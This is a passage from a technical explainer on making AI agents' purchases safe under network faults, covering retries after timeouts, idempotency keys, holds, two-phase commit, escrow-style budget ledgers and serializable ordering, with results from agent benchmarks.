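Li also tested harnesses that delay a repeated request for a set time plus the documented lookup lag, then check. Late requests all went through after 90 seconds in one version of the test, and after anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours in the other. The success rates below count only episodes where the task was done and nothing happened twice.

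| Assumed limit on the delay | Success, delay always 90 s | Success, delay 40 s to 2 h | Simulated minutes per episode, varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the agent decides | 39% | 34% | 2.8 |
| 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 |
| 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 |
| 15 minutes | not tested | 71% | 14.3 |
| 1 hour | not tested | 84% | 49.9 |

With the fixed delay, a two-minute limit was enough for 99% success and increased the time per episode from 2.9 to 3.8 minutes. If an airline guaranteed a limit that short, waiting would solve the problem. With the varying delay, 16% of episodes still failed after an hour's wait. Li also ran an idealised harness that knew exactly when each request would land. It succeeded in 99% of episodes and took 19.5 minutes on average, and no policy based on waiting could do better.

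Li chose the range of delays, so the percentages would differ for a real provider. The longest possible delay in this test was two hours, and a firm that knew this could wait that long, though a customer watching a fare probably would not.

### The general rule

In *Global Coherence*, Heng generalizes this argument beyond payments as the Observation-Aliasing Impossibility Theorem. Different worlds can give the decision maker the same observation, so a policy that always picks a valid action exists exactly when, for every possible observation, at least one action is valid in all the worlds that produce that observation.

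In one direction of the proof, a policy chooses the same action whenever it sees the same thing, so that action must be valid in every world that looks the same. The other direction builds a policy by picking, for each observation, an action that is valid in all the worlds that produce it. Heng credits older work on indistinguishable situations in distributed computing, which includes the Two Generals proof.

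When the ticket request times out, the agent must resend it in the first world and leave it alone in the other two. No action is valid in all three, so no policy can always be right.

Choosing at random does not solve this problem. If *k* look-alike worlds each need a different action, the best success rate that a policy can guarantee is 1/*k*. Because the worlds look the same, the policy chooses each action with the same probability in all of them. No action is right in more than one world, so the success rates across the *k* worlds add up to at most 1, and at least one of them is 1/*k* or less. The bound depends on the number of different actions needed, which may be smaller than the number of hidden states. With one ticket, the agent needs either to pay again or to do nothing, so the bound is 1/2. With an order for two tickets, the agent may need to reorder both, one or neither, so the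 bound falls to 1/3.

This is only a worst-case guarantee. If 99 in 100 timeouts at some airline came from requests that never ran, an agent that always retried would be right 99% of the time. In the remaining 1% of cases it would buy a second ticket, so whether always retrying is good enough depends on what that ticket costs.

The theorem also suggests how the problem might be avoided. If asking a human operator counts as valid in every world, the worlds share a valid action and the problem disappears, though asking causes a delay. An idempotency key, an identifier that lets the provider recognise a repeated request, is meant to make retrying valid in every world. A lookup helps only if its result distinguishes between worlds that need different actions. The airline's list of charges shows whether a charge has appeared, but if none has, the agent can't tell whether the charge never ran or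 is still in flight.

Heng tested this point directly in the tasks with a hidden log entry, where longer reasoning and voting had failed to help. With a query tool that could read the hidden entry, the model got 40 out of 40 correct. A similar tool that returned only notes the model could already see left it at 13. In a companion study with 80 new tasks, the smaller model Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 76 as if the hidden event had changed nothing, rather than guessing at random. Software that treats every timeout as a failure is built on the same assumption.

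### What an arbiter can see and what stays hidden

Halpern and Moses say a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know it. An arbiter that handles all the firm's requests and replies has roughly that combined knowledge. If the flight agent restarts and forgets its first request, the arbiter still has a record of it and can stop a replacement agent from buying the ticket again. If two agents have each sent a $600 request and the list shows one charge, each agent might assume the charge is its own. The arbiter can tell that one request is still unaccounted for, although it can't tell which without a reference number. It can also record how long each provider takes to respond and set waiting times accordingly, but the next response may take longer.

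None of this shows the arbiter what is in the airline's queue. Heng proves that agents who only exchange messages among themselves cannot learn anything beyond what their combined observations already contained. So if nobody at the firm can see whether the first request is still waiting, they cannot find out by pooling what they know. The arbiter also cannot stop the network from delivering one of its requests twice.

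LIMBO gives some idea of how much this missing information matters. Li gave one harness a complete and accurate record of every effect that had already happened, which is more than any lookup could provide. Its exactly-once success rate across all the faults in that experiment was still limited to 80%, because it had no information about requests that had yet to take effect. A second harness had that information too, and reached 87% by holding back any retry whose original was still going to take effect. Of the 105 episodes in which it still produced a duplicate, 95% involved double delivery to a service that could not recognise repeats. An arbiter on the firm's side would have less information than either harness, so it could not exceed 87% with LIMBO's services and mix of faults.

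The rest has to come from the provider. In Liu and colleagues' simulator, one kind of lookup reads the status of the original operation and reports "not executed" only once that operation has ended and can no longer take effect. A list of charges, by contrast, shows only what has already happened. Li recommends that every tool that changes something offer a status query, and that providers publish limits on both lookup lag and time in flight. If the airline could confirm that the first request could no longer take effect, the arbiter could then let the flight agent try again. Until then, the arbiter has to treat the $600 as possibly spent.

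## How can a repeated request be kept from taking effect twice?

An agent often can't find out whether its request took effect, but when the service recognises repeats, the agent doesn't need to know. The service can recognise them by an idempotency key, which stays the same on every attempt at one purchase. Suppose the airline accepts such keys, and the flight agent sends its $600 request with the key K71 at 10:00:00 and retries with the same key at 10:00:40. The retry arrives first, and the airline issues a ticket. When the delayed original arrives at 10:01:30, the airline finds K71 in its records and sends back the existing confirmation number, so the customer gets one ticket and pays $600 once.

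### What the service does with the key

The payment company Stripe describes its own version in Stripe's *Idempotent requests*. In general, the method works like this:

1. The client generates a key and sends it with the payment request.
2. The service adds the key to a table with a uniqueness constraint, a database rule that allows only one row per key.
3. If the key is new, the service makes the payment and saves its response in that row.
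4. If the key is already there, the service makes no payment and returns the saved response.

The service has to add the key before it pays, because two copies of a request may arrive together. If it checked for the key, paid, and only then saved the key, it could find no key for either copy and pay twice. The constraint lets only one copy add the row. There is no saved response to return for the other copy yet, so the service reports a conflict. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells clients to wait after such a conflict and try again with the same key, since a new key could start a second payment.

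A service can also crash after making a change but before recording it. *Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2015) addresses this with RIFL, a mechanism for calls between computers in large storage systems. A RIFL server saves a completion record, with the call's identifier and result, in the same indivisible step as the change itself, so a crash can't leave one without the other. If the data later moves to another server, the record moves with it so that a retry finds it there. RIFL added 530 nanoseconds to a write that took 13.5 microseconds.

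A payment provider has a harder task when a bank moves the money, because the provider cannot update its own database and the bank's records in one step. Stripe tells clients that a payment may have gone through even when its server returns an internal error (status 500). The older version of its interface, API v1, saves that error and returns it to every retry with the same key. The key then prevents a second payment, but the client cannot tell from the retries whether the first one happened.

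### Changed requests and expired keys

If the fare rises to $620 before the retry, the agent may send the new price with the old key. The airline could return the $600 confirmation, but that would answer a different request from the one the agent just sent. Stripe instead compares the parameters and returns an error if they differ. Stripe's *Requests that reuse idempotency tokens but alter request parameters* (2015) introduced this check; earlier versions returned an error only when a client reused a key for a different type of operation. Before changing the request, a client must confirm that the original did not succeed and is no longer running. It can then send the new request with a new key.

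Services also delete old keys. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in API v1 and has a 30-day window in API v2, while Lead Bank keeps them for 48 hours. If a client reuses a key after Stripe has deleted it, Stripe treats the request as new and may charge the customer again. Stripe therefore tells v1 clients to stop retrying after 24 hours, with either the old key or a new one, and to look for the payment in its records. It tells them to contact support if they still can't work out what happened.

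In RIFL, each client holds a lease, a time-limited registration that it must keep renewing. The server checks the lease on every call and refuses the call if the lease has lapsed. The client may still not know whether its original call ran, but it cannot accidentally run it again. Lee and colleagues rejected fixed expiry times for RIFL because a client that lost its connection for longer than the expiry time could come back and repeat a completed call undetected.

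Providers have no common standard for keys yet. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose one at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The previous version, by Jena and Dalal (2025), expired on 18 April 2026, and version 08 revived the proposal as a working-group draft on 22 October. This version will expire on 25 April 2027 unless the group updates or adopts it. The draft would require services to publish their rules for when keys expire, and it recommends separate errors for a changed request and for one that is still running. Stripe, Adyen and Worldpay already use a header with the proposed name, but PayPal has its own header and Square puts the key in the body of the request. Jena and colleagues also warn that a client can't rely on a key unless it already knows the service will honour it.

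In July 2026, King Yew C, in *Response to Consultation*, asked the Financial Stability Board, an international body that makes recommendations on financial regulation, to add keys to its proposed controls for agents that make payments. The Board's draft covered unauthorised or mistaken actions by agents. King Yew C wanted it to cover "an agent doing the right thing twice" as well, because a duplicate payment looks legitimate unless something checks for repeats. The response is one person's submission, and King Yew C declares a commercial interest as the founder of a company that builds infrastructure for purchases by agents.

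### A proof that keys are enough

Li proves that checking alone cannot prevent duplicates without a limit on delays. Proposition 2 then proves that keys can prevent them if the service executes the request for each key at most once, returns the original outcome to repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. A client can then keep sending the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement, and the effect will happen exactly once, whether the original request never ran, ran without a reply, ran in part, arrived twice or is still in flight.

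The proof shows that at most one message takes effect, because the original request, every retry and every copy the network makes carry the same key. It also shows that at least one does, because the client keeps sending until the service acknowledges the request.

Stripe's API v1 meets these assumptions only in part. The client in the proposition may have to retry for days, but v1 guarantees to keep the key for only 24 hours. If a client has received a saved internal error, v1 keeps returning that error, so retrying may never produce an acknowledgement. The key therefore prevents a duplicate payment for 24 hours but does not guarantee that the payment is made at all. API v2 comes closer because it tries to finish failed or partly failed work when a client retries.

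Li also tested keys in LIMBO, the benchmark of simulated office services. In the standard version, only two of the eleven kinds of action that create something new on every call accept a key. Li compared this with a version that differs only in that all eleven accept one. Agents then attached a key in 98% of the episodes with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The table gives duplicate rates for four models combined. The last column shows the rates with a guard added, which is a layer in the harness that attaches missing keys.

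| Fault | Few actions accept keys | All actions accept keys | All accept keys, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request ran but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| The request ran but the service returned an error | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| The request was still in flight | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Only half of a batch ran | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% | 0% |

With the guard, agents completed the task without duplicates in 99% of episodes across all faults. The rate was still lowest for late requests, at 93%. Keys also saved time. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, agents with keys and no guard succeeded in 92% of episodes and took 0.9 simulated minutes on average. The harness that assumed a one-hour limit succeeded in 84% and took about 50 minutes.

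The remaining duplicates came from the way agents handled their keys. In 432 cases, the agent repeated a late request with its original key, and none of these produced a duplicate. In 56 cases, the agent had sent the first request without a key, and 68% of these produced a duplicate. Adding a key on the retry doesn't help, because the original request is still being processed without one. In two cases, the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end, and both produced a duplicate. Li recommends that the harness assign one fixed key to each intended action and overwrite any other key the model supplies on a retry.

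### Models can pick the wrong key

Liu and colleagues found another way for models to mishandle keys. In RetryBench, they told three GPT-5.6 models that a software task had timed out, gave them the original key, and explained that only this key would make a retry safe. In some prompts they added a second, useless key, which they described in various ways. A real agent might find such a key in a log of someone else's request.

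GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in all 40 decisions when it saw no other key. When it also saw a spare key labelled a "candidate recovery key", it reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions, retried with the spare in 11 and left the task unresolved in 19. When the same spare was labelled an "alternative key string", Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions. Across three more phrasings of each kind, it did so in 27 of 120 and 113 of 120 decisions, respectively. The other two models, Sol and Terra, reused the valid key in 40 of 40 decisions under every description in the main test.

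The researchers chose the wordings and the four tasks, and they ran the models with reasoning switched off, so Luna might do better in ordinary use. But the harness already tracks which key belongs to which request, so a firm gains little by having the model choose the key.

### A key must identify the purchase

If the harness creates the keys, it needs a rule for deciding when two requests should have the same one. Mansoor and colleagues propose a formula in *Verified Tool Calls*:

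*k* = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

A hash turns its inputs into a short code. Identical inputs always give the same code, and different inputs almost never do. The payload is the content of the request, such as the hotel, dates and price. The timestamp bucket is the period the request falls in, such as 10:00 to 10:05. The table applies the formula to four situations, assuming that the service honours keys and that the original request takes effect.

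| Situation | Purchases intended | Keys | Purchases made |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent retries within the same period | 1 | Same | 1 |
| An agent retries in a later period, with a newly computed key | 1 | Different | 2 |
| Two agents carry out the same task | 1 | Different | 2 |
| An agent deliberately makes the same purchase twice in one period | 2 | Same | 1 |

The late retry risks a duplicate only if the software computes the key again. In Mansoor and colleagues' procedure, the wrapper receives the key once and can safely reuse it for its single retry. But if the harness restarts, or the model repeats the call after the wrapper reports failure, the formula may produce a new key. With five-minute periods and a retry after 40 seconds, about 13% of retries (40 seconds out of 300) would fall into the next period. One-hour periods would lower this to about 1%, but would also merge more purchases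 that the customer wanted separately.

If a customer requests a room by chat and repeats the request by email, and a different agent handles each message, the formula gives the two requests different keys because it includes agent_id. This happens even if both agents choose the same room at the same price. Leaving out agent_id would help only if the payloads matched exactly. If one agent wrote "late arrival" in the notes field and the other wrote "arriving after 10 pm", the hashes would still differ.

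The opposite error occurs when a customer wants two identical rooms and one agent books them in separate requests. The second request gets the same key as the first, so the hotel returns the first confirmation. The agent may then report two rooms when only one is booked.

A retry must reuse the old key, while a deliberate second purchase needs a new one. Both can have the same agent, action, payload and period, so no way of combining these four inputs can reliably tell them apart. Only the customer's order shows whether a request is a retry or a second purchase.

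Mansoor and colleagues ran Google's Gemini Flash-Lite as a single agent on two simulated tasks, but they did not test the formula on these situations. At the highest fault level, their complete wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. The baseline agent retried without checking and sent no keys, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the keys from that of the checks.

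### How an arbiter can issue keys

An arbiter can instead assign a key to each item in the order. The firm might record the customer's trip as two items, one flight and one room, each with its own number. When an agent first asks to buy the room, the arbiter generates a random key, saves it with the item number and the exact request, and only then contacts the hotel. Any agent that retries the purchase gets the same key, even if it has restarted or is taking over from another agent. If the customer wants two identical rooms, the order has two room items and each gets its own key.

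*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies a similar rule in a runtime for agents. The runtime gives each operation one lasting identity before first contacting a provider, and every later stage shares it. Stripe likewise suggests deriving a key from something like a shopping cart number, though it also accepts random keys. Jena and colleagues warn that attackers could guess simple keys and retrieve other clients' saved responses, so random keys are safer where a service protects its records poorly. However, the firm can't work out a random key again if it loses its own record.

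If the firm's software turns the chat message and the email into two separate orders, the arbiter will issue two keys and the hotel will make two bookings, even if the customer intended only one purchase. Keys cannot prevent this, so the firm has to recognise the repeated message when it takes the order, perhaps by asking the customer.

The arbiter also needs the outcome of the previous attempt. If the bank declines the firm's card, the customer still wants the room, but a request with the old key may only return the saved refusal. The arbiter can issue a new key for another card once it has confirmed that the first attempt failed permanently. While the outcome is unknown, it has to resend the saved request unchanged with the old key, because a model that rewrites the request may change a detail and get an error.

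The arbiter needs a record of whether the provider accepts idempotency keys, how long the provider keeps them and when the first attempt went out. Stripe's keys identify an operation within one account, so agents that pay through different accounts could send the same key and still pay twice. Hotels don't share their records of keys either, so if one agent has requested a room at one hotel and another agent tries a second hotel, the arbiter has to refuse the second request itself.

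## How can agents reserve money, seats and rooms before committing?

An idempotency key can stop an airline from issuing two tickets, but it can't ensure that the customer also gets a hotel room. For most trips, the firm wants both bookings or neither. The standard database method for this is two-phase commit, in which every party promises to complete its part before any part becomes final. Airlines and hotels seldom make that promise to outsiders. They offer holds instead, which are weaker mainly because they expire.

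### Two-phase commit

Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe transactions spread over several computers. Each participant looks after its own records, and a coordinator collects their answers. If the airline and the hotel were participants and the firm's arbiter were the coordinator, a booking would work like this:

1. Prepare: the arbiter asks the airline and the hotel to get ready.
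2. Vote: a participant that can do its part saves that part to disk, enters a "prepared" state and tells the arbiter. A participant that can't do its part aborts.
3. Commit: if both have prepared, the arbiter records a decision to commit and sends it to both. If either refuses or takes too long, the arbiter tells both to abort.

The airline can drop out for any reason until it votes. Once it has told the arbiter that it is prepared, it must keep the seat until it hears the decision and must be able to issue the ticket even if its computers crash and restart in the meantime.

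This promise can leave the airline and hotel stuck if the arbiter crashes just after both have voted yes. The airline can't release the seat, because the arbiter may already have told the hotel to commit. It can't issue the ticket either, because the arbiter may have decided to abort. Asking the hotel doesn't help if the hotel is also waiting. Both stay blocked until someone repairs the arbiter.

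Gray and Lamport's solution, Paxos Commit, uses 2*F* + 1 coordinators and makes progress as long as *F* + 1 are working, so three computers can tolerate the failure of one. But all three would belong to the travel firm, and although they would protect the hotel if one of the firm's computers broke, they would not prevent a delay if a customer took two days to decide.

### Why outsiders seldom get this promise

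A hotel that prepared a room in this sense would let the travel firm decide how long the room stayed off sale. The hotel couldn't set a deadline for releasing the room, because the airline might have issued the ticket just before then. It would take this risk with every client, including those with unreliable software.

Ordinary databases add a technical problem, because they lock a record while a transaction is changing it. O'Neil (1986), in *The Escrow Transactional Method*, points out that nobody else can use the record until the transaction is decided. If a hotel kept a single count of free rooms for each night, one hesitating traveller could stop all sales for that night. O'Neil compares this to a corporation that loses access to its whole American bank account while it completes one deal abroad. A real company would move the money for the deal into a separate account and keep using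 the rest.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026), which presents a design for authorizing agents' actions, acknowledges that the firm's ledger and an outside tool generally can't share one transaction. In its design, the ledger marks an action as "prepared" before the call goes out and as "committed" when the tool returns a receipt with the matching key. Two-phase commit also uses the term "prepared", but here only the firm has prepared, and the tool hasn't guaranteed anything.

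### Holds on cards, seats and rooms

A hold reserves something for a limited time. The holds that matter for a trip differ in who benefits and what happens if nobody acts before the deadline.

| Arrangement | What it keeps aside | If nobody acts by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Card authorization | The firm's money, for the hotel | The hotel loses its guarantee of payment |
| Held flight order | A seat, for the customer | The airline releases the seat |
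| Temporary room hold | A room, for the customer | The hotel puts the room back on sale |
| Room with free cancellation | A room, for the customer | The booking stands, and cancelling now costs money |

A hotel can reserve a customer's money by asking their bank to authorize a card payment, then take the money later by capturing the payment. According to Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method*, hotels often authorize the full price before a guest arrives and capture it at checkout. If the hotel captures less than it authorized, Stripe releases the rest. Most payments allow only one capture. If the hotel cancels the authorization instead, no money has moved, so nobody needs a refund, as Stripe's *Payment capture strategies* explains.

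Stripe gives merchants seven days to capture an authorized online payment that the customer starts with a major card brand. For Visa payments that the merchant starts, the limit is four days and 18 hours. Stripe's *Place an extended hold on an online card payment* describes extensions of up to 30 days for eligible payments. Without an extension, a hotel that expects a guest in three weeks may need a second authorization. Stripe suggests in its support pages that merchants get the new authorization before releasing the old one, but warns that some banks will probably hold the money twice for a few days. A $360 room could then take up $720 of the card's limit, and the bank might decline a purchase that fits the trip's budget.

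Releasing a hold can also take time. The payment company Mollie says in *Place a hold for a payment* that it can't guarantee a release will succeed, because the bank that issued the card decides whether and when to free the money. Some payment methods, such as iDEAL, don't support holds. Software settings can turn an expected hold into a charge. WooCommerce's *Authorize and Capture Guide* for online shops warns that some configurations collect payment for agents' orders automatically, even when the shop's owner has chosen to collect it later.

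A flight hold reserves a seat but doesn't always fix its price. Duffel, a company that connects travel sellers to airlines, offers holds on over 200 airlines, according to its *Hold Order & Pay Later Support Expanded Across 200+ Airlines*. The airline releases the seat if the order isn't paid for by a deadline. The order may also have a price guarantee, which can end before that deadline. In an example in Duffel's *Holding Orders and Paying Later*, the price guarantee ends on 1 June and payment is due by 20 June, so for 19 days the customer has a seat but no guaranteed price. Duffel returns an error if the travel seller tries to pay an outdated price or if the airline has changed the schedule. It doesn't notify the seller of schedule changes to a held order before payment.

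The rest of the trip can also affect whether a hold is available. Travelport runs a booking system for travel agents. Its *Hold Booking and Defer Payment* says they can hold a paid seat on Delta and pay for it later, but not if the booking also includes flights on certain other carriers, such as United.

### Try, confirm or cancel

Engineers who build software from separately run services combine holds in a pattern called try-confirm/cancel. In the "try" step, the arbiter requests a hold from each provider. If it gets them all, it confirms each one, and if any provider refuses, it cancels the holds it has. Confirmations and cancellations must be safe to repeat, so the arbiter sends them with idempotency keys where it can.

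A cancellation can arrive before the request it is meant to cancel. Suppose the arbiter asks for a room, gets no reply, and sends a cancellation that reaches the hotel first. If the hotel discards the cancellation because it finds no hold, it will create the hold when the original request arrives. The hotel therefore has to remember the cancellation and refuse the late request. If it doesn't, the unwanted hold will at least expire on its own. Expiry also releases the extra room when an agent holds rooms for both a Friday and a Saturday departure and then forgets one of them.

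The pattern resembles two-phase commit, with "try" in place of "prepare". The main difference is that a provider can let a hold expire, while a prepared participant in two-phase commit can't back out by itself. The table shows how an expired hold can leave a customer with a flight and no room.

| Time | Arbiter | Airline | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Asks for both holds | Holds a $620 seat until 18:00 | Holds a $360 room until 12:30 |
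| 12:27 | Gets the customer's approval and checks both holds | Still holds the seat | Still holds the room |
| 12:28 | Pays for the non-refundable ticket | Starts processing the payment | Still holds the room |
| 12:30 | Waits for the airline | Is still processing the payment | Releases the room |
| 12:31 | Receives the ticket number and tries to confirm the room | Has issued the ticket | Refuses, because another guest has the room |

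Both holds were valid when the arbiter decided to go ahead. Under two-phase commit, the hotel would still have had to keep the room at 12:31. The arbiter could have avoided this delay by sending both confirmations at 12:28, but one could still have failed after the other succeeded.

Confirming a refundable room before buying the ticket is safer. The arbiter also needs spare time before each deadline, because a confirmation sent at 12:29:50 may reach the hotel after 12:30. If neither purchase is refundable, neither sequence is completely safe, since the first purchase can succeed and the second fail.

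### Reserving money from a shared limit

Holds at the airline and hotel don't protect the firm's $1,000 budget. Heng's experiment showed that teams can overspend a shared limit even when they can see how much they have used. O'Neil's escrow method prevents this by setting money aside before anyone spends it.

O'Neil designed the method for quantities that many transactions use at once, such as stock in a warehouse. A transaction asks the database to set aside the most it might need. The database agrees only if it could still honour every earlier reservation, whatever combination of them people eventually use or cancel. For a budget, this comes down to a simple rule:

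available = limit − spent − reserved

The ledger must check the available amount and make the reservation in one indivisible step, so that two agents can't claim the same money. Zhang's runtime for agents first rejects any operation too large for the budget. This check doesn't set anything aside, so the runtime also makes a lasting reservation before it contacts a provider.

The table shows the trip budget from the first reservation to the last payment, and how much would remain if the firm spent none of the reserved money.

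| Event | Spent | Reserved | Available | Remaining if reservations go unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Reserve $620 for the flight | $0 | $620 | $380 | $1,000 |
| Refuse a $450 room | $0 | $620 | $380 | $1,000 |
| Reserve $360 for another room | $0 | $980 | $20 | $1,000 |
| The airline takes $620 | $620 | $360 | $20 | $380 |
| The hotel captures $350, and the ledger releases $10 | $970 | $0 | $30 | $30 |

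O'Neil tracks the lowest and highest amounts that could remain, shown in the last two columns. The ledger rejects the $450 room because only $380 is certain to be left. The higher figure shows whether a later request could succeed. While the flight is on hold, the room could still fit if the customer drops the flight. Once the firm has bought the ticket, at most $380 can be left, so the room can't fit.

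The method avoids deadlock by refusing a request at once instead of making the agent wait. Suppose the flight agent has reserved $600 and the hotel agent has reserved $350. Each then needs another $100, but only $50 is free. If both waited without giving up what they had, they would wait forever. After a refusal, the hotel agent can look for a cheaper room or release its reservation.

A reservation has to cover the highest possible charge. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that makes agents prove that each action respects an agreement. Its main example is a family trip with a limit of 2,000 EUR. The system counts commitments, including fees, against that limit and treats the amount of each booking as a cap on what the provider may charge. In the ledger above, the $360 could be a $350 room plus $10 for a tax that turned out not to apply. If the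 hotel could charge $385 instead, the trip would cost $1,005 even though every reservation had fit the budget. Stripe lets merchants capture more than they authorized on certain online card payments, so the firm can't assume that the original amount is always a cap.

### When the reply to a capture is lost

Suppose the hotel has captured its $350, but the confirmation to the firm is lost. The ledger still shows $620 spent, $360 reserved and $20 available. If the arbiter assumed the payment had failed and released the $360, $380 would be available. The hotel agent could then book a $370 room elsewhere, and the trip would cost $620 + $350 + $370 = $1,340. If the arbiter instead keeps the $360 reserved, it refuses the second room. When it receives confirmation that the hotel took $350, it releases the remaining $10.

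*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the same error with two agents that may each make one payment. The first agent sends a payment and gets no reply, so a controller returns its allowance to the shared budget. The second agent has already made its payment and now makes another with the returned allowance. When the first agent's payment goes through late, the two agents have made three payments with permission for two. No timeout is long enough to rule this out, because the payment may still be in transit when the timeout expires.

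Zhu and Wang's protocol puts doubtful money into a separate category and requires every unit of the budget to be in exactly one place:

available + in transfer + reserved + in doubt + spent + written off = limit

Money leaves the "in doubt" category in one of three ways. If a receipt shows the actual charge, the ledger releases any remainder. If the provider proves that the request never took effect and never will, the ledger releases the whole amount. Otherwise, someone can write the money off, and it stays unavailable for good. Zhang's runtime similarly releases a reservation if it has confirmation that the operation never started, and charges the maximum if the outcome is unclear and it has no better measurement.

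Even after a card hold ends, the arbiter should keep the firm's reservation until it has evidence that the hotel can no longer collect. *Place a hold on a payment method*, by the payment company Airwallex, warns merchants that a bank may reject a capture after several months, but says the money may still arrive.

Zhu and Wang have the arbiter save the reservation before it sends the payment request. If the arbiter crashes between these steps, some money may stay reserved for a payment it never sent. If it sent the request first, a crash could leave a real charge with no reservation to cover it.

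Zhu and Wang prove that actual charges, plus the highest possible cost of every doubtful payment, stay within the limit. The proof assumes that every payment passes through a gateway that recognises repeats, caps charges and reliably reports outcomes. They checked limited versions of the design with automated tools and tested it by crashing small database programs, but did not test it with real payment providers. If a provider can't recognise repeats, their method still does not release doubtful money, but the firm may have to write some of it off.

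### One ledger or separate quotas?

With one central ledger, any agent can use whatever money is available. But agents have to contact the ledger before each purchase, so an agent that loses its connection must stop buying.

Zhu and Wang prove that the firm can't avoid this problem without dividing the budget. Suppose $600 is left and two of the firm's offices lose contact with each other. If only one office receives a request for $600, it should approve it. If both receive one, neither can tell that the other has too, so both approve and the firm spends $1,200. To stay within the limit, the firm must either let a disconnected office refuse affordable purchases or divide the money beforehand.

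A database can enforce a shared limit by dividing it among copies of the database. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) gives the example of a counter that starts at 40 and must not fall below 10. That leaves 30 units to spend, so three copies can take ten each. Each copy spends its own units without contacting the others, and a copy that runs short either rejects the request or tries to get more units from another copy. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) applies this technique to a health system's budget. *Scaling Out Acid Applications with Operation Partitioning* (2018) describes ticket sellers that each take a share of the tickets and contact one another only when a share sells out.

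| | One ledger | Fixed quotas | Transferable quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can agents exceed the limit together? | No, if checking and reserving are one step | No, if the quotas add up to no more than the limit | No, if both sides can never spend the same money |
| Extra delay | A request to the ledger before every purchase | None | None until an agent runs short |
| If an agent loses its connection | It must stop | It can spend its own quota | It can spend its own quota but can't get more |
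| Unused budget | Only money tied up in reservations | Whatever each agent has left | Leftovers, until agents transfer them |

Quotas work best when purchases are small compared with each share. If the firm divided $1,000 equally among ten agents, none could book a $360 room, even though nobody had spent anything. If the flight agent has $600 and the hotel agent has $400, the flight agent can buy the $620 ticket only if the hotel agent transfers $20. Neither agent can spend that $20 during the transfer. If the reply to the transfer is lost, the hotel agent can't simply take the money back, because the flight agent may already have accepted it.

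Errors in dividing the budget can let agents exceed the limit. In *Concordat*, a system for structuring agents' work, an agent that hands a task to another also transfers part of its own budget. *Concordat* (2026) reports that an early version let an agent increase its own budget by transferring a negative amount to another. The developers fixed this in the next version.

A single ledger seems the better choice for the trip because the travel firm makes only a few large purchases, and a request to its own ledger should take much less time than a booking. Quotas might suit thousands of small charges, such as paid searches. Running a central ledger across many machines still takes some work. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents exceeding their budgets, enforces limits within a single program. It proposes a central reservation service for larger systems but leaves building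 it to future work.

### What holds cost the provider

A hotel that holds its last room may turn away a guest who would have paid for it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the travel firm drops its hold on a $350 room and, if it does, a 30% chance that the hotel has turned away another guest and can't resell the room. The hold then costs the hotel 0.4 × 0.3 × $350 = $42 on average. Agents may add to this cost even when their owners aren't hoarding rooms to keep them from competitors, because software can request many holds at once and compare them later.

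A shorter hold lowers the chance that the hotel loses a guest, but gives the customer less time to decide. The hotel could instead ask for a deposit and keep it if the firm drops the room. With the figures above, the deposit would have to be $105 to cover the average loss, because the hotel keeps it only 40% of the time. The firm's ledger should count a deposit as spent as soon as the firm pays it. The rest of the $360 can stay reserved.

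The hotel can also accept more holds than it has rooms, expecting some customers to drop out. If it accepts 12 holds for 10 rooms, and each customer independently has a 60% chance of confirming, there is about a 2% chance that more than 10 will confirm and the hotel will have to refuse someone whose hold is still valid. The risk could be much higher if customers don't decide independently, for example because their agents all react to the same concert announcement.

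## How can conflicting actions be put in a safe order?

An arbiter can keep a trip within its budget and still let an agent book the wrong day. Khan's *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* gives a hypothetical example in which the flight agent reads "14 June" from the shared trip record and spends several seconds drafting its request. Meanwhile, the customer moves the trip to 21 June through another agent. The flight agent then books 14 June. The date is wrong even though nothing has malfunctioned and the airline has sold the ticket the firm requested.

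The flight agent acted on an outdated value because another agent changed it after the flight agent had read it. Ordinary programs can make the same mistake, but agents take far longer between reading a value and acting on it. *Position*, a 2026 conference presentation on conflicts between agents, says that a model takes seconds to minutes to reason, while a tool runs in milliseconds. Other agents can change the trip several times while the flight agent is deciding what to buy.

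### What counts as a safe order

Database engineers usually aim for serializability, which means concurrent work has the same result as if the agents had run one after another in some order. *CoAgent* splits this into two requirements. Each agent must see what it would have seen at its place in that order, and every record must end up as it would have if the agents had run in that order.

Suppose the agent that changes the date first looks for existing tickets and warns the customer if it finds one.

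| Order | What the agents see | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flight agent, then date agent | The flight agent reads 14 June, and the date agent finds a ticket | A ticket for 14 June, and a warning before the date changes |
| Date agent, then flight agent | The date agent finds no ticket, and the flight agent reads 21 June | A ticket for 21 June |
| Both at once | The date agent finds no ticket, and the flight agent reads 14 June | A ticket for 14 June, a trip on 21 June and no warning |

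Running both agents at once produces an outcome that neither order would produce, so it is not serializable. Engineers can detect this by drawing an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first must have come earlier. The flight agent read the date before it changed, so an arrow runs from the flight agent to the date agent. The date agent looked for tickets before one existed, so another arrow runs back. These arrows form a loop, so no order can satisfy both. Work is serializable if its arrows form no loop.

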